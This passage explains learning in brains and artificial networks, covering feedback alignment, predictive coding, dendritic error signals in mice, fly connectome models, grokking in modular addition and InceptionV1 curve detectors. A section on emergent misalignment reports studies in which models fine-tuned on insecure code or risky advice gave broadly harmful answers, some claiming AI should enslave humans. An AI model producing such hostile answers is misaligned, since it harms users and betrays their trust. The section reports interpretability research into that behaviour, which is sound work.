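The error signal at h₁ in that training step was −0.4 × 0.8, where 0.8 was the weight from h₁ to the output. In a brain, that weight would be the strength of a synapse at the far end of h₁'s axon, the fibre that carries its spikes to other cells. Chemicals travel back along axons, but orders of magnitude too slowly to deliver this information in time. A separate set of fibres could carry the errors back, but each would need to keep the same strength as its forward partner as learning changed both. Stephen Grossberg called this the weight transport problem.

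Lillicrap and colleagues found that the copies are unnecessary. In their method, feedback alignment, the errors travel back through fixed random weights, and the forward weights adapt to those random weights.

A chain of one input, one hidden neuron and one output shows how this can work. Suppose the neurons only multiply, the input and the target are both 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The weight w into the hidden neuron starts at 0, and the output weight v starts at −0.5. The feedback weight is fixed at +1, so its sign is opposite to that of v. Because the output is too low, the feedback raises w. While v is negative, this pushes the output the wrong way, and after six corrections it has dropped from 0 to −0.21. But the hidden neuron is now active, so the ordinary rule for the last layer raises v. After ten corrections v is positive, like the feedback weight, and the output climbs towards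 1.

In larger networks, the error signals for a whole layer form a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. Feedback is useful as long as its direction is, on average, less than 90° from the one backpropagation would give. Random feedback starts at about 90° because any two unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are roughly at right angles, as *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* points out. In the networks that Lillicrap and colleagues trained, the angle soon shrank but never reached zero.

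On a standard test of reading handwritten digits, feedback alignment misread 2.1% and backpropagation 2.4%, averaged over 20 runs. With half of the forward and half of the feedback connections removed at random, feedback alignment still misread only 2.4%. But handwritten digits are an easy test. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that feedback alignment and related methods did much worse than backpropagation on large collections of photographs. The brain may not need exact copies of its weights, but random feedback alone is probably too crude for harder tasks.

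### Signed errors and separate phases

Error signals can be negative, but a cell cannot fire a negative number of spikes. Backpropagation also alternates between a forward and a backward pass, whereas the cortex receives new input all the time. If errors travelled through the same cells as ordinary signals, the two would mix.

One proposed solution uses the shape of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Signals from earlier stages of processing arrive mostly near the cell body. Feedback from later stages arrives mostly at the far end of the apical dendrite, a long branch that reaches towards the brain's surface. Errors could collect there without disturbing the cell's output much, so the network would not need separate phases. The dendrite could also represent both positive and negative errors, by being more or less active than expected from the cell body's activity.

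Another proposal is that dedicated neurons signal errors. In humans, monkeys, mice and birds, experimenters have recorded cells that respond when a stimulus differs from what was expected. Such cells could signal negative errors by firing below their resting rate, or separate groups of cells could signal positive and negative errors.

### Predictive coding and prospective configuration

Predictive coding is the best-developed theory with separate error neurons. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and an error neuron holds the difference between a unit's actual activity and the prediction. Half the sum of the squared errors is called the energy. During learning, the input and output units are fixed at the observed values while the hidden units adjust their activity to minimize the energy. The weight update then has the same form as in backpropagation, the receiver's error times the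 sender's activity, but here both factors are present at the synapse.

Modellers used to see the change in hidden activity as a problem and tried to keep it small, because a small change brings the weight updates close to those of backpropagation. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that the change is an advantage. In what they call prospective configuration, the network first finds the activity it should have had, and the weights then change to make that activity more likely next time.

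Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose one input feeds one hidden unit, which feeds a sound unit and a smell unit. All weights and activities are 1, and each unit only multiplies its inputs by their weights and adds the results. The target is 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

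Backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden unit and the weight from there to the sound unit. The smell unit depends on the same hidden unit, so its output falls too, although it was right. In predictive coding, the hidden unit first settles at ⅔, where the energy is lowest. At that value the smell unit has an error of +⅓, so its incoming weight rises and makes up for part of the loss. With learning rates of 0.2 for backpropagation and 0.5 for predictive coding, which lower the sound output about equally, one step gives:

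| | Sound | Smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| Target | 0 | 1 |
| After backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After predictive coding | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Song and colleagues report that a 15-layer image classifier learned faster than with backpropagation, and that a network alternating between two tasks forgot less. The advantage was largest when the weights changed after each example, as they presumably must in an animal.

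They also simulated an experiment in which people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course. The screen was blue when the push went one way and red when it went the other. Later, the push that had been paired with blue sometimes came with a red screen, and this still changed how people moved the next time the screen was blue. A small predictive coding network reproduced the effect because the push reactivated the hidden unit for the blue context. In the backpropagation network, that unit stayed inactive, so its outgoing weights didn't change. Fitting existing data makes the theory more plausible but doesn't show that the brain learns this way.

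Predictive coding doesn't remove the weight transport problem either, since it normally needs equal weights in both directions. Song and colleagues reply that the forward and backward weights receive identical changes, so weights that start equal stay equal. If they start different, a steady decay of all the weights would gradually erase the difference.

Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, try to answer several objections with one simulated circuit. Each area has one population of pyramidal cells for ordinary signals and another for errors, with connections between areas based on measurements in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. Both populations and the learning process run continuously. The error cells respond linearly, so their output can be negative. A real cell could only imitate this by firing at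 a resting rate and dropping below it. Max and colleagues say that earlier models that calculate errors inside dendrites fail beyond two areas. Those models also need inhibitory cells that exactly copy the activity of pyramidal cells, which Max and colleagues consider unlikely.

### Neurons that excite or inhibit

Most nerve cells either excite all the cells they contact or inhibit all of them, a pattern known as Dale's principle. An artificial neuron can have both positive and negative outgoing weights, and training can change their signs.

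This difference is one of the easier ones to remove. The XOR network already obeys Dale's principle, because both inputs and h₁ have only positive outgoing weights and h₂ has only a negative one. In general, a modeller can fix the sign of each neuron's outgoing weights and let training change only their size. An excitatory neuron can still inhibit some cells indirectly by exciting inhibitory cells that connect to them, an arrangement that is common in the cortex. The restriction makes some networks larger or slower to train, but it doesn't affect where the error signal comes from.

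### Teaching signals in mouse cortex

For a long time nobody could test directly whether neurons receive individual error signals, because an experimenter who records a cell while an animal learns usually doesn't know whether more activity in that cell would help or hurt performance. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this by using a brain-computer interface to choose which cells' activity would help and which would hurt. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, and the details here come from the January 2025 preprint.

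Researchers linked the activity of eight or ten neurons in the cortex of each of six mice to the angle of a striped pattern on a screen. They randomly split the neurons into two equal groups. Activity in the "plus" neurons turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the "minus" neurons turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got a drop of sugar water. The researchers set the difficulty so that ordinary activity would succeed about half the time. From the ninth day on, the mice succeeded in more than 75% of trials on average. The mice learned mainly by reducing activity in the minus neurons.

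Francioni and colleagues used a fluorescent protein to record each cell's activity at two points on its apical dendrite, one near the cell body and one far from it. The two signals usually rose together, so the researchers fitted a line relating them and measured how far each event at the distant point lay above or below it. In the plus neurons, the distant signal was relatively strong while the error was shrinking and relatively weak while it was growing. The minus neurons showed the opposite pattern. A single broadcast signal would have affected both groups in the same way. The reversal appeared in all six mice and remained when the analysis included only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both conditions.

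The distant signals are faint. A classifier using those from the last two seconds of a trial could tell successful from unsuccessful trials with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

In other mice, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells that act on the far ends of the dendrites. The opposite signals in the two groups disappeared, and the mice learned less well. The missing signals may not be the only reason, because the light also made the pyramidal cells active less often overall. The researchers recalibrated the difficulty with the light on, so the target is unlikely to have become too hard to reach.

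In a March 2026 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Mark Harnett, who led the research, calls the result the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. It is good evidence that such signals exist, but they may not be the ones backpropagation uses. The signals in the dendrites tracked whether the error was rising or falling, whereas backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues also don't know where the signals originate, or whether they change synapses or only help control activity from moment to moment. The second possibility is realistic because *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, a study of mice in a licking task, also found differences between dendrites and cell bodies in signals related to correcting a movement.

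Learning in the brain can be fast and precise, whatever the mechanism. *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* describes an experiment in which a single neuron in a mouse's motor cortex controlled how fast a reward approached. Across 78 sessions with ten mice, performance improved clearly within the first 40 trials, which typically took about seven minutes.

### One cortical cell as a deep network

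Many nerve cells do more than add up their inputs as a single unit, which is how the comparison has treated them so far. *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks* describes how the dendrites of large pyramidal cells can produce their own spikes when enough nearby inputs arrive together. *Dendrites and Efficiency* reviews what these spikes add. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel found that predicting the firing rate of a simulated pyramidal cell took a two-layer network, with a hidden unit for each dendritic branch and an output unit for the cell body. Some dendrites also produce calcium spikes that are largest when the input barely passes the threshold and shrink as it gets stronger. A single branch can therefore compute XOR, because one active input can cause a large response while two together cause a small one.

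In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex and predict its individual spikes to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough, so much of the complexity came from those receptors.

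This doesn't mean that a cell contains a seven-layer network. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* puts the seven-layer version at 9.2 million parameters and notes that four layers did nearly as well. Its own four-layer version had 31 million, mainly because it divided time into finer steps, so the parameter count depends heavily on how the imitation represents time. But one artificial neuron is clearly a poor substitute for one pyramidal cell, and comparing the number of weights in a language model with the number of synapses in a brain is a poor guide to their relative abilities.

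### What a wiring diagram tells biologists

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete one for the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Forty years later, they still can't predict the worm's behaviour from it. The map shows which cells touch and how many synapses they share, but it doesn't directly show how strong a synapse is or whether it excites or inhibits. It also leaves out chemicals that spread between cells without using synapses. The file of a trained artificial network has no such gaps, since it contains the sign and size of every weight.

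The wiring can still point to likely functions. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* mentions an analysis that rediscovered several known circuits from the worm's wiring. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the connections in the fruit fly's visual system to predict that six little-studied cell types respond to the orientation of shapes. Experimenters can test this prediction.

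Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined the wiring with knowledge of what the circuit is for. They built a network of 45,669 model neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections taken from the fly's connectome. They set the sign of each connection using data on the chemicals and receptors that each cell type uses. The strength of a connection was the number of synapses times a factor shared by all connections between the same two cell types. This left only 734 unknown numbers, and they used backpropagation to find values that let the network detect motion in video. They used it only to fill in these missing values and did not claim that flies learn this way.

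The training used no recordings from real flies, so such recordings could be used to test the models. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. The typical prediction was correct for all 32 cell types with a known preference for light getting brighter or darker. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors. Models with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted the preferences for brighter or darker light well, but they did poorly on the direction of motion.

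Even with both the wiring and the task specified, training did not always produce the right mechanism. Among the 50 versions, one group had T4c cells that responded to upward motion, as they do in real flies, and another had T4c cells that responded to downward motion. Their average errors on the motion task were 5.297 and 5.316, respectively, so performance alone barely distinguished the two groups. Recording from one cell type would show which group was right, because the versions with correct T4c responses also had correct responses in two of the cell types that feed T4c.

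Lappalainen and colleagues then examined when the method should work, using artificial networks that read handwritten digits. They kept a trained network's wiring diagram, discarded its weights and trained a new network with the same wiring. When only 10% of the possible connections existed, the activity of matching neurons in the two networks had a typical correlation of 0.85. With 80% of the connections, the correlation was 0.38, because a densely connected network can do the same task in many ways. When they also supplied rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density.

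## How does an organised mechanism form in the weights?

Gradient descent adjusts the weights step by step with no plan for the final network, yet trained networks contain parts that work together, such as the two hidden neurons that detected symmetry in Rumelhart and colleagues' 1986 network. Researchers can watch such a mechanism form in a small network by saving copies of the weights throughout training. The best-studied case is a small transformer that learned to add numbers arranged in a circle.

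### Memorising first, generalising later

The hours on a clock face start again after 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Modular addition works the same way with any number of positions. In addition mod 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 20 gives 7.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. It had a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. The model received two numbers, a and b, and output a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. Each correction used all the training pairs, so there was one correction per epoch, or pass through the data. They used AdamW with a decay strength of 1, which is ten times the common value and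 shrank every weight by 0.1% per correction.

The model soon memorised the training pairs and answered them all correctly, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs before rising to nearly 100% after about 10,000. Alethea Power and colleagues had described this pattern in small transformers in 2022 and named it grokking.

### The algorithm in the weights

The model has no information about the order of the numbers at the start. Each number is just a separate label with its own random vector. Nanda and colleagues worked out from the trained weights that the model places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. It does this in three steps, for several frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number:

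1. The embedding matrix, which holds the starting vector for each number, turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into products, which give the cosine and sine of the sum:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output matrices compute, for every possible answer c:
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

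The third step needs only multiplication by fixed weights, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each answer c. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113.

The numbers are easier to follow with a modulus of 5. Take a = 3 and b = 4, so the right answer is 2. With k = 1, each number is 72° further round the circle, which puts 3 at 216° and 4 at 288°. The cosine of the sum is (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809, and the sine works out to 0.588. These are the coordinates of 144°, which is the position of 2. The scores for all five answers, with k = 1 and k = 2, are:

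| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to identify the right answer here, but a second widens the gap between its score and those of the wrong answers. With 113 positions, one frequency would leave hardly any gap, because the right answer scores 1 and some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The trained model used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For example, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. If all five frequencies count equally, that wrong answer totals about 1.4, while the right answer totals 5.

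### How the researchers checked it

The first clue was that the weights were periodic. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and if the numbers were random, all 56 possible frequencies would contribute roughly equally. In the embedding matrix, only six frequencies contributed substantially, and later parts of the model made significant use of five of them.

Nanda and colleagues then multiplied together the two matrices between the neurons and the scores. The product has 113 rows and 512 columns, but they could reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its size using only ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. In the ten directions that these patterns read from, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activations. A single frequency also explained more than 85% of the activity of each of 433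 of the 512 neurons.

Ablation gave the strongest evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, and removing any other frequency did no harm. When the researchers removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the remainder had been making the predictions slightly worse. When they instead removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 that results from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

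### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to measure how far the mechanism had developed in each saved copy. They calculated a restricted loss using only the parts of the scores that belong to the mechanism. They also calculated an excluded loss on the training pairs after removing the five frequencies. A memorised solution should still work without those five because it is spread over many frequencies.

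| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the model gradually shifts from memorised answers to the new mechanism without any visible change in accuracy. The mechanism is largely complete by the time the model suddenly succeeds on unseen pairs. That success comes when the memorised solution, which had been interfering with the answers to those pairs, disappears.

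Weight decay explains why the model keeps changing after it has fitted the training data. By then the loss is close to zero, so the gradient hardly favours either solution, but the decay keeps shrinking every weight. The circular mechanism produces equally good scores with smaller weights, so it gradually takes over. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply during cleanup. Training with less decay delayed grokking, and without decay or some other restraint on the network, grokking never happened in these models. With enough training pairs, both losses fell together, with no delay.

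This explanation depends on hindsight, because calculating the restricted loss during training requires knowing which five frequencies the finished model will use. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures don't predict when the change will happen, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work. Language models also change abruptly, for example when they develop attention heads that continue repeated sequences, but they have no single known algorithm to measure progress against.

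### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that similar networks can solve the same task with different algorithms. The researchers trained transformers on addition mod 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant value, a restriction that makes it hard for the network to multiply its inputs. They called the algorithm that adds angles the clock. They also found a second algorithm, common in the networks with constant attention, which they called the pizza.

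The pizza algorithm uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6. The pair 8 and 10 also adds up to 6 mod 12, and its midpoint lies in the direction of 9, directly opposite 3. So every pair that adds up to 6 mod 12 has its midpoint on the line from 3 to 9, and each of the other sums has its own line. Finding the midpoint takes only addition, and ignoring which end of the line the point is on takes only an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

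The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint between 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, as is the midpoint between 1 and 7, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish these sums. In general, the pizza score is the clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for nearly opposite numbers. The network avoids this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer on another. A pizza network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle left in its embeddings and 91.4% with three.

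Zhong and colleagues used that extra factor to tell the two types apart. In each of three circles of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. Networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the researchers increased the strength of attention, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not explain.

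Later work disputes the distinction between the clock and pizza algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one network of each type from Zhong and colleagues and examined the totals at the neurons before the ReLU. In both networks, the totals for all neurons with the same frequency formed the same flat disc, as the pizza algorithm would produce. After analysing many more networks, they concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in both types, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every set.

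The disagreement is partly about which stage of the network to examine. Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the final scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared an earlier stage, and two networks could match at that stage but differ later. Both sides accept that these networks use a few frequencies, but how the networks combine the two inputs is less certain.

### Why each neuron settles on one frequency

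Nanda and colleagues identified the finished mechanism but did not explain why gradient descent found it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why, for a two-layer network with 512 neurons trained on addition mod 23.

After training, each neuron's incoming weight for the number j follows a wave, cos(wj + φ), and its outgoing weight for the answer j follows another wave of the same frequency, cos(wj + ψ). The phases φ and ψ shift the waves sideways. If the neuron squares its total, the result includes the term cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). Multiplying this by the outgoing weight for c gives, among other terms,

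½ cos(w(a + b − c) + 2φ − ψ)

This peaks at the right answer only if ψ equals 2φ, and the trained neurons satisfied that condition almost exactly. The analysis carries over to ReLU neurons. When He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in a trained network with a square or an absolute value, the network still answered every pair correctly.

Before training, a neuron's random weights are a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. Every frequency grows during training, but at different rates. The corrections to a neuron's incoming weights scale with its outgoing weights, and vice versa, so a frequency grows faster if it starts out larger in both or if its phases are already close to the right relation. This growth compounds, so a small initial lead is enough for one frequency to dominate the neuron, and the random starting weights determine which one. Each neuron's output is still noisy, but the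 neurons' phases are spread evenly round the circle, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds their outputs.

He and colleagues also found grokking when they trained on 75% of the pairs. In their account, which differs slightly from the earlier one, the frequencies were already growing while the network memorised, so the memorised solution was a noisy version of the final one. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron.

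In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues tested the idea that memorising competes with a general mechanism. They reasoned that memorising more examples requires larger weights, whereas the general mechanism needs weights of the same size for any number of examples. A network that has already generalised should therefore go back to memorising if it continues training on few enough examples. Near the number of examples at which both solutions need equally large weights, it should generalise only partly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, experiments confirmed both predictions. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that grokking was soon found in networks simpler than transformers, although some researchers had suspected that it was peculiar to transformers.

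Most of these analyses begin by describing the weights as waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that this assumes part of what needs explaining, and tries instead to derive the waves from statistics of the training data. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues from the task itself. Addition gives the same result in any order or grouping, and a network that has learned both properties well enough must, under some continuity assumptions, arrange its numbers along a closed loop.

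### The strongest patterns come first

Compounding growth also affects the order in which a network learns things. In 2013 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the equations that describe learning in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU or similar function. These networks can compute only what a single layer could, but they learn differently because the correction to each layer depends on the weights in the others.

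They split the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with a strength s, as in the description of Muon. If the starting weights are small and balanced between two layers, the network's version of a pattern, u, grows at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

with time measured in suitable units. Growth is slow while u is tiny, then speeds up, and stops when u reaches s. Suppose one pattern has strength 4, another has strength 1, and both start at 0.001. The strong pattern reaches 99% of its final size at time 1.6, when the weak one has reached only 2.5% of its own. The weak one is half learned at about 3.5. A smooth process can therefore look like a series of sudden steps.

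In one of their examples, a network learned the properties of living things. It separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and only later one bird from another, because the broad distinctions account for more of the data. Real networks are not linear, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly, but a similar order can appear. The modular addition network that He and colleagues trained first memorised the training pairs that occurred in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Its accuracy on training pairs that occurred in only one order fell to zero before it learned them too.

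### Low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already contain many mechanisms. It could build new ones or change how strongly the model uses the existing ones. A popular form of fine-tuning makes this easier to study because it restricts how the weights can change.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves this matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

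W + BA

With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts only their combined 65,536 entries, which is 0.4% as many as W has. B usually starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until the first correction.

The product BA can change every entry of W, but not independently. For an input x, A computes eight weighted sums and B turns them into a change in the output, so the update can respond to only eight patterns in the input. With a rank of 1, A and B together have 8,192 entries, and the update responds to a single pattern by adding some multiple of one fixed vector to the output.

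In 2024 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues found some evidence that fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms. They studied how a language model tracks which object is in which box. Versions of the model fine-tuned on other material, including arithmetic, did this better but used largely the same circuit as the original.

### Broad misalignment from a small update

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. The researchers fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Some claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers had first reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. In the original experiments, such answers made up 20% of responses to eight selected questions and 6% of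 responses to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

Later in 2025, Turner and colleagues found that a single rank-1 update was enough. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on risky financial advice. Such an update can only add multiples of one vector to the output of one matrix. How the rest of the model uses that vector depends on weights that fine-tuning didn't change. One vector probably couldn't make answers on so many topics hostile unless the model already had some mechanism for producing hostile answers.

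Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for that mechanism in the same model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the residual stream were similar across four unrelated topics, and he extracted a small set of directions from them. When he removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

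This is good evidence that the directions existed before fine-tuning and can cause the behaviour. It is less clear that they explain only the broad effect, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the intended narrow behaviour. Nadaf started from an instruction-trained model, so he can't say which stage of training created the directions. Blocking them in the weight gradient instead of the activations made no difference, which suggests that training can reach the same activity through other changes to the weights.

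Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, searched for the components involved in emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned three copies of a smaller Qwen model with rank-32 updates, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how much they pushed activity in a misaligned direction, and the same three heads were in the top five in all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. The test used just nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

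A model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice without changing in other ways. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that this narrow solution exists, but the researchers had to add a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities to obtain it. Without the penalty, training produced the broad solution, which reached a lower loss and was less sensitive to small disturbances. As in grokking, several sets of weights fit the training examples, and training favours the more efficient one. The original model also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

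Rao and colleagues are more cautious about the effect itself, because most of the rapid recovery they first saw disappeared when they controlled for answer length. Their misaligned model had seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice and to stay aligned despite further bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the lengths matched, the model could become misaligned again. The direction of the adapter's weights also turned suddenly, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment, but the turn didn't consistently coincide with a change in the answers.

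## Can a circuit be read from the weights of an image network?

A short formula gives every right answer in modular addition, which greatly helped the researchers who decoded how a network does it, but nobody has a formula for recognising a dog. In 2018 Chris Olah nevertheless began trying to read algorithms from the weights of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier from Google that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. He and his colleagues at OpenAI published most of their findings in 2020 and 2021 as a series of articles in the online journal Distill.

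Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the series with three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in the activations, and often to single neurons.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study these circuits rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks do different tasks.

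"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called its three claims speculative and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. Even the first claim in "Zoom In" was controversial when the paper was published. Some researchers thought that image networks responded mainly to texture, and that people had misread the neurons that seemed to detect objects.

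### Making hidden weights visible

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image, much as an MLP layer does at every position in a text. A connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, often 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. If the top left weight is positive, activity of the earlier neuron above and to the left of a position raises the later neuron's total at that position.

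People had long displayed first-layer weights as pictures, because these weights connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels. In later layers, a grid of weights is hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons at either end respond to. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) used feature visualisation to show this. A program starts with a random image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one neuron's activation. It uses the gradient, as training does, but changes the image instead of the weights. The resulting picture works like a variable name for the neuron. The researchers then drew the grid of weights between two such pictures, usually starting with the largest weights.

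Sometimes a few patterns summarised many grids of weights. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons that the researchers had not expected to find. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object when the background is out of focus. Most of the incoming weights of six such neurons could be summarised by two patterns, one for fine detail and one for smoothness, in different arrangements.

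Voss and colleagues multiplied the weight matrices between layers, ignoring the ReLUs, to see how a neuron affects another one several layers later. They called the results expanded weights, and later work calls such products virtual weights. Expanded weights can be misleading. In the XOR network, the path from x₁ to the output through h₁ contributes 1 × 1, and the path through h₂ contributes 1 × (−2), so the expanded weight is −1. But turning on x₁ alone raises the output from 0 to 1, because the ReLU holds h₂ at zero.

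Voss and colleagues found the same problem in InceptionV1. Some of its neurons detect a boundary regardless of which side has the fine detail. An earlier neuron that responds to fine detail can strongly excite or inhibit them, depending on the image, but the two effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the connection seems not to exist.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

The most thorough study, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), examined just ten neurons in the fifth layer, mixed3b. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at a different orientation. The researchers expected to spend a week on these neurons, but the work took months.

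Feature visualisation produced a curve every time, even when the researchers set it up to favour varied images. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's activity gradually fell and the activity of the next neuron in the family rose. Some of the curves they drew themselves activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and sharp angles produced weaker responses than smooth curves. However, barely visible changes in a drawing could greatly alter the neurons' activity.

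Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated one of the neurons. The photographs that activated it most reliably showed curves at the expected orientation. Weak activations were far more common and much less clear. When the researchers weighted each photograph by the size of its activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and some of the photographs did contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed. These results are strong evidence about what the neuron does when it is very active, but weaker evidence about what it does when it is less active.

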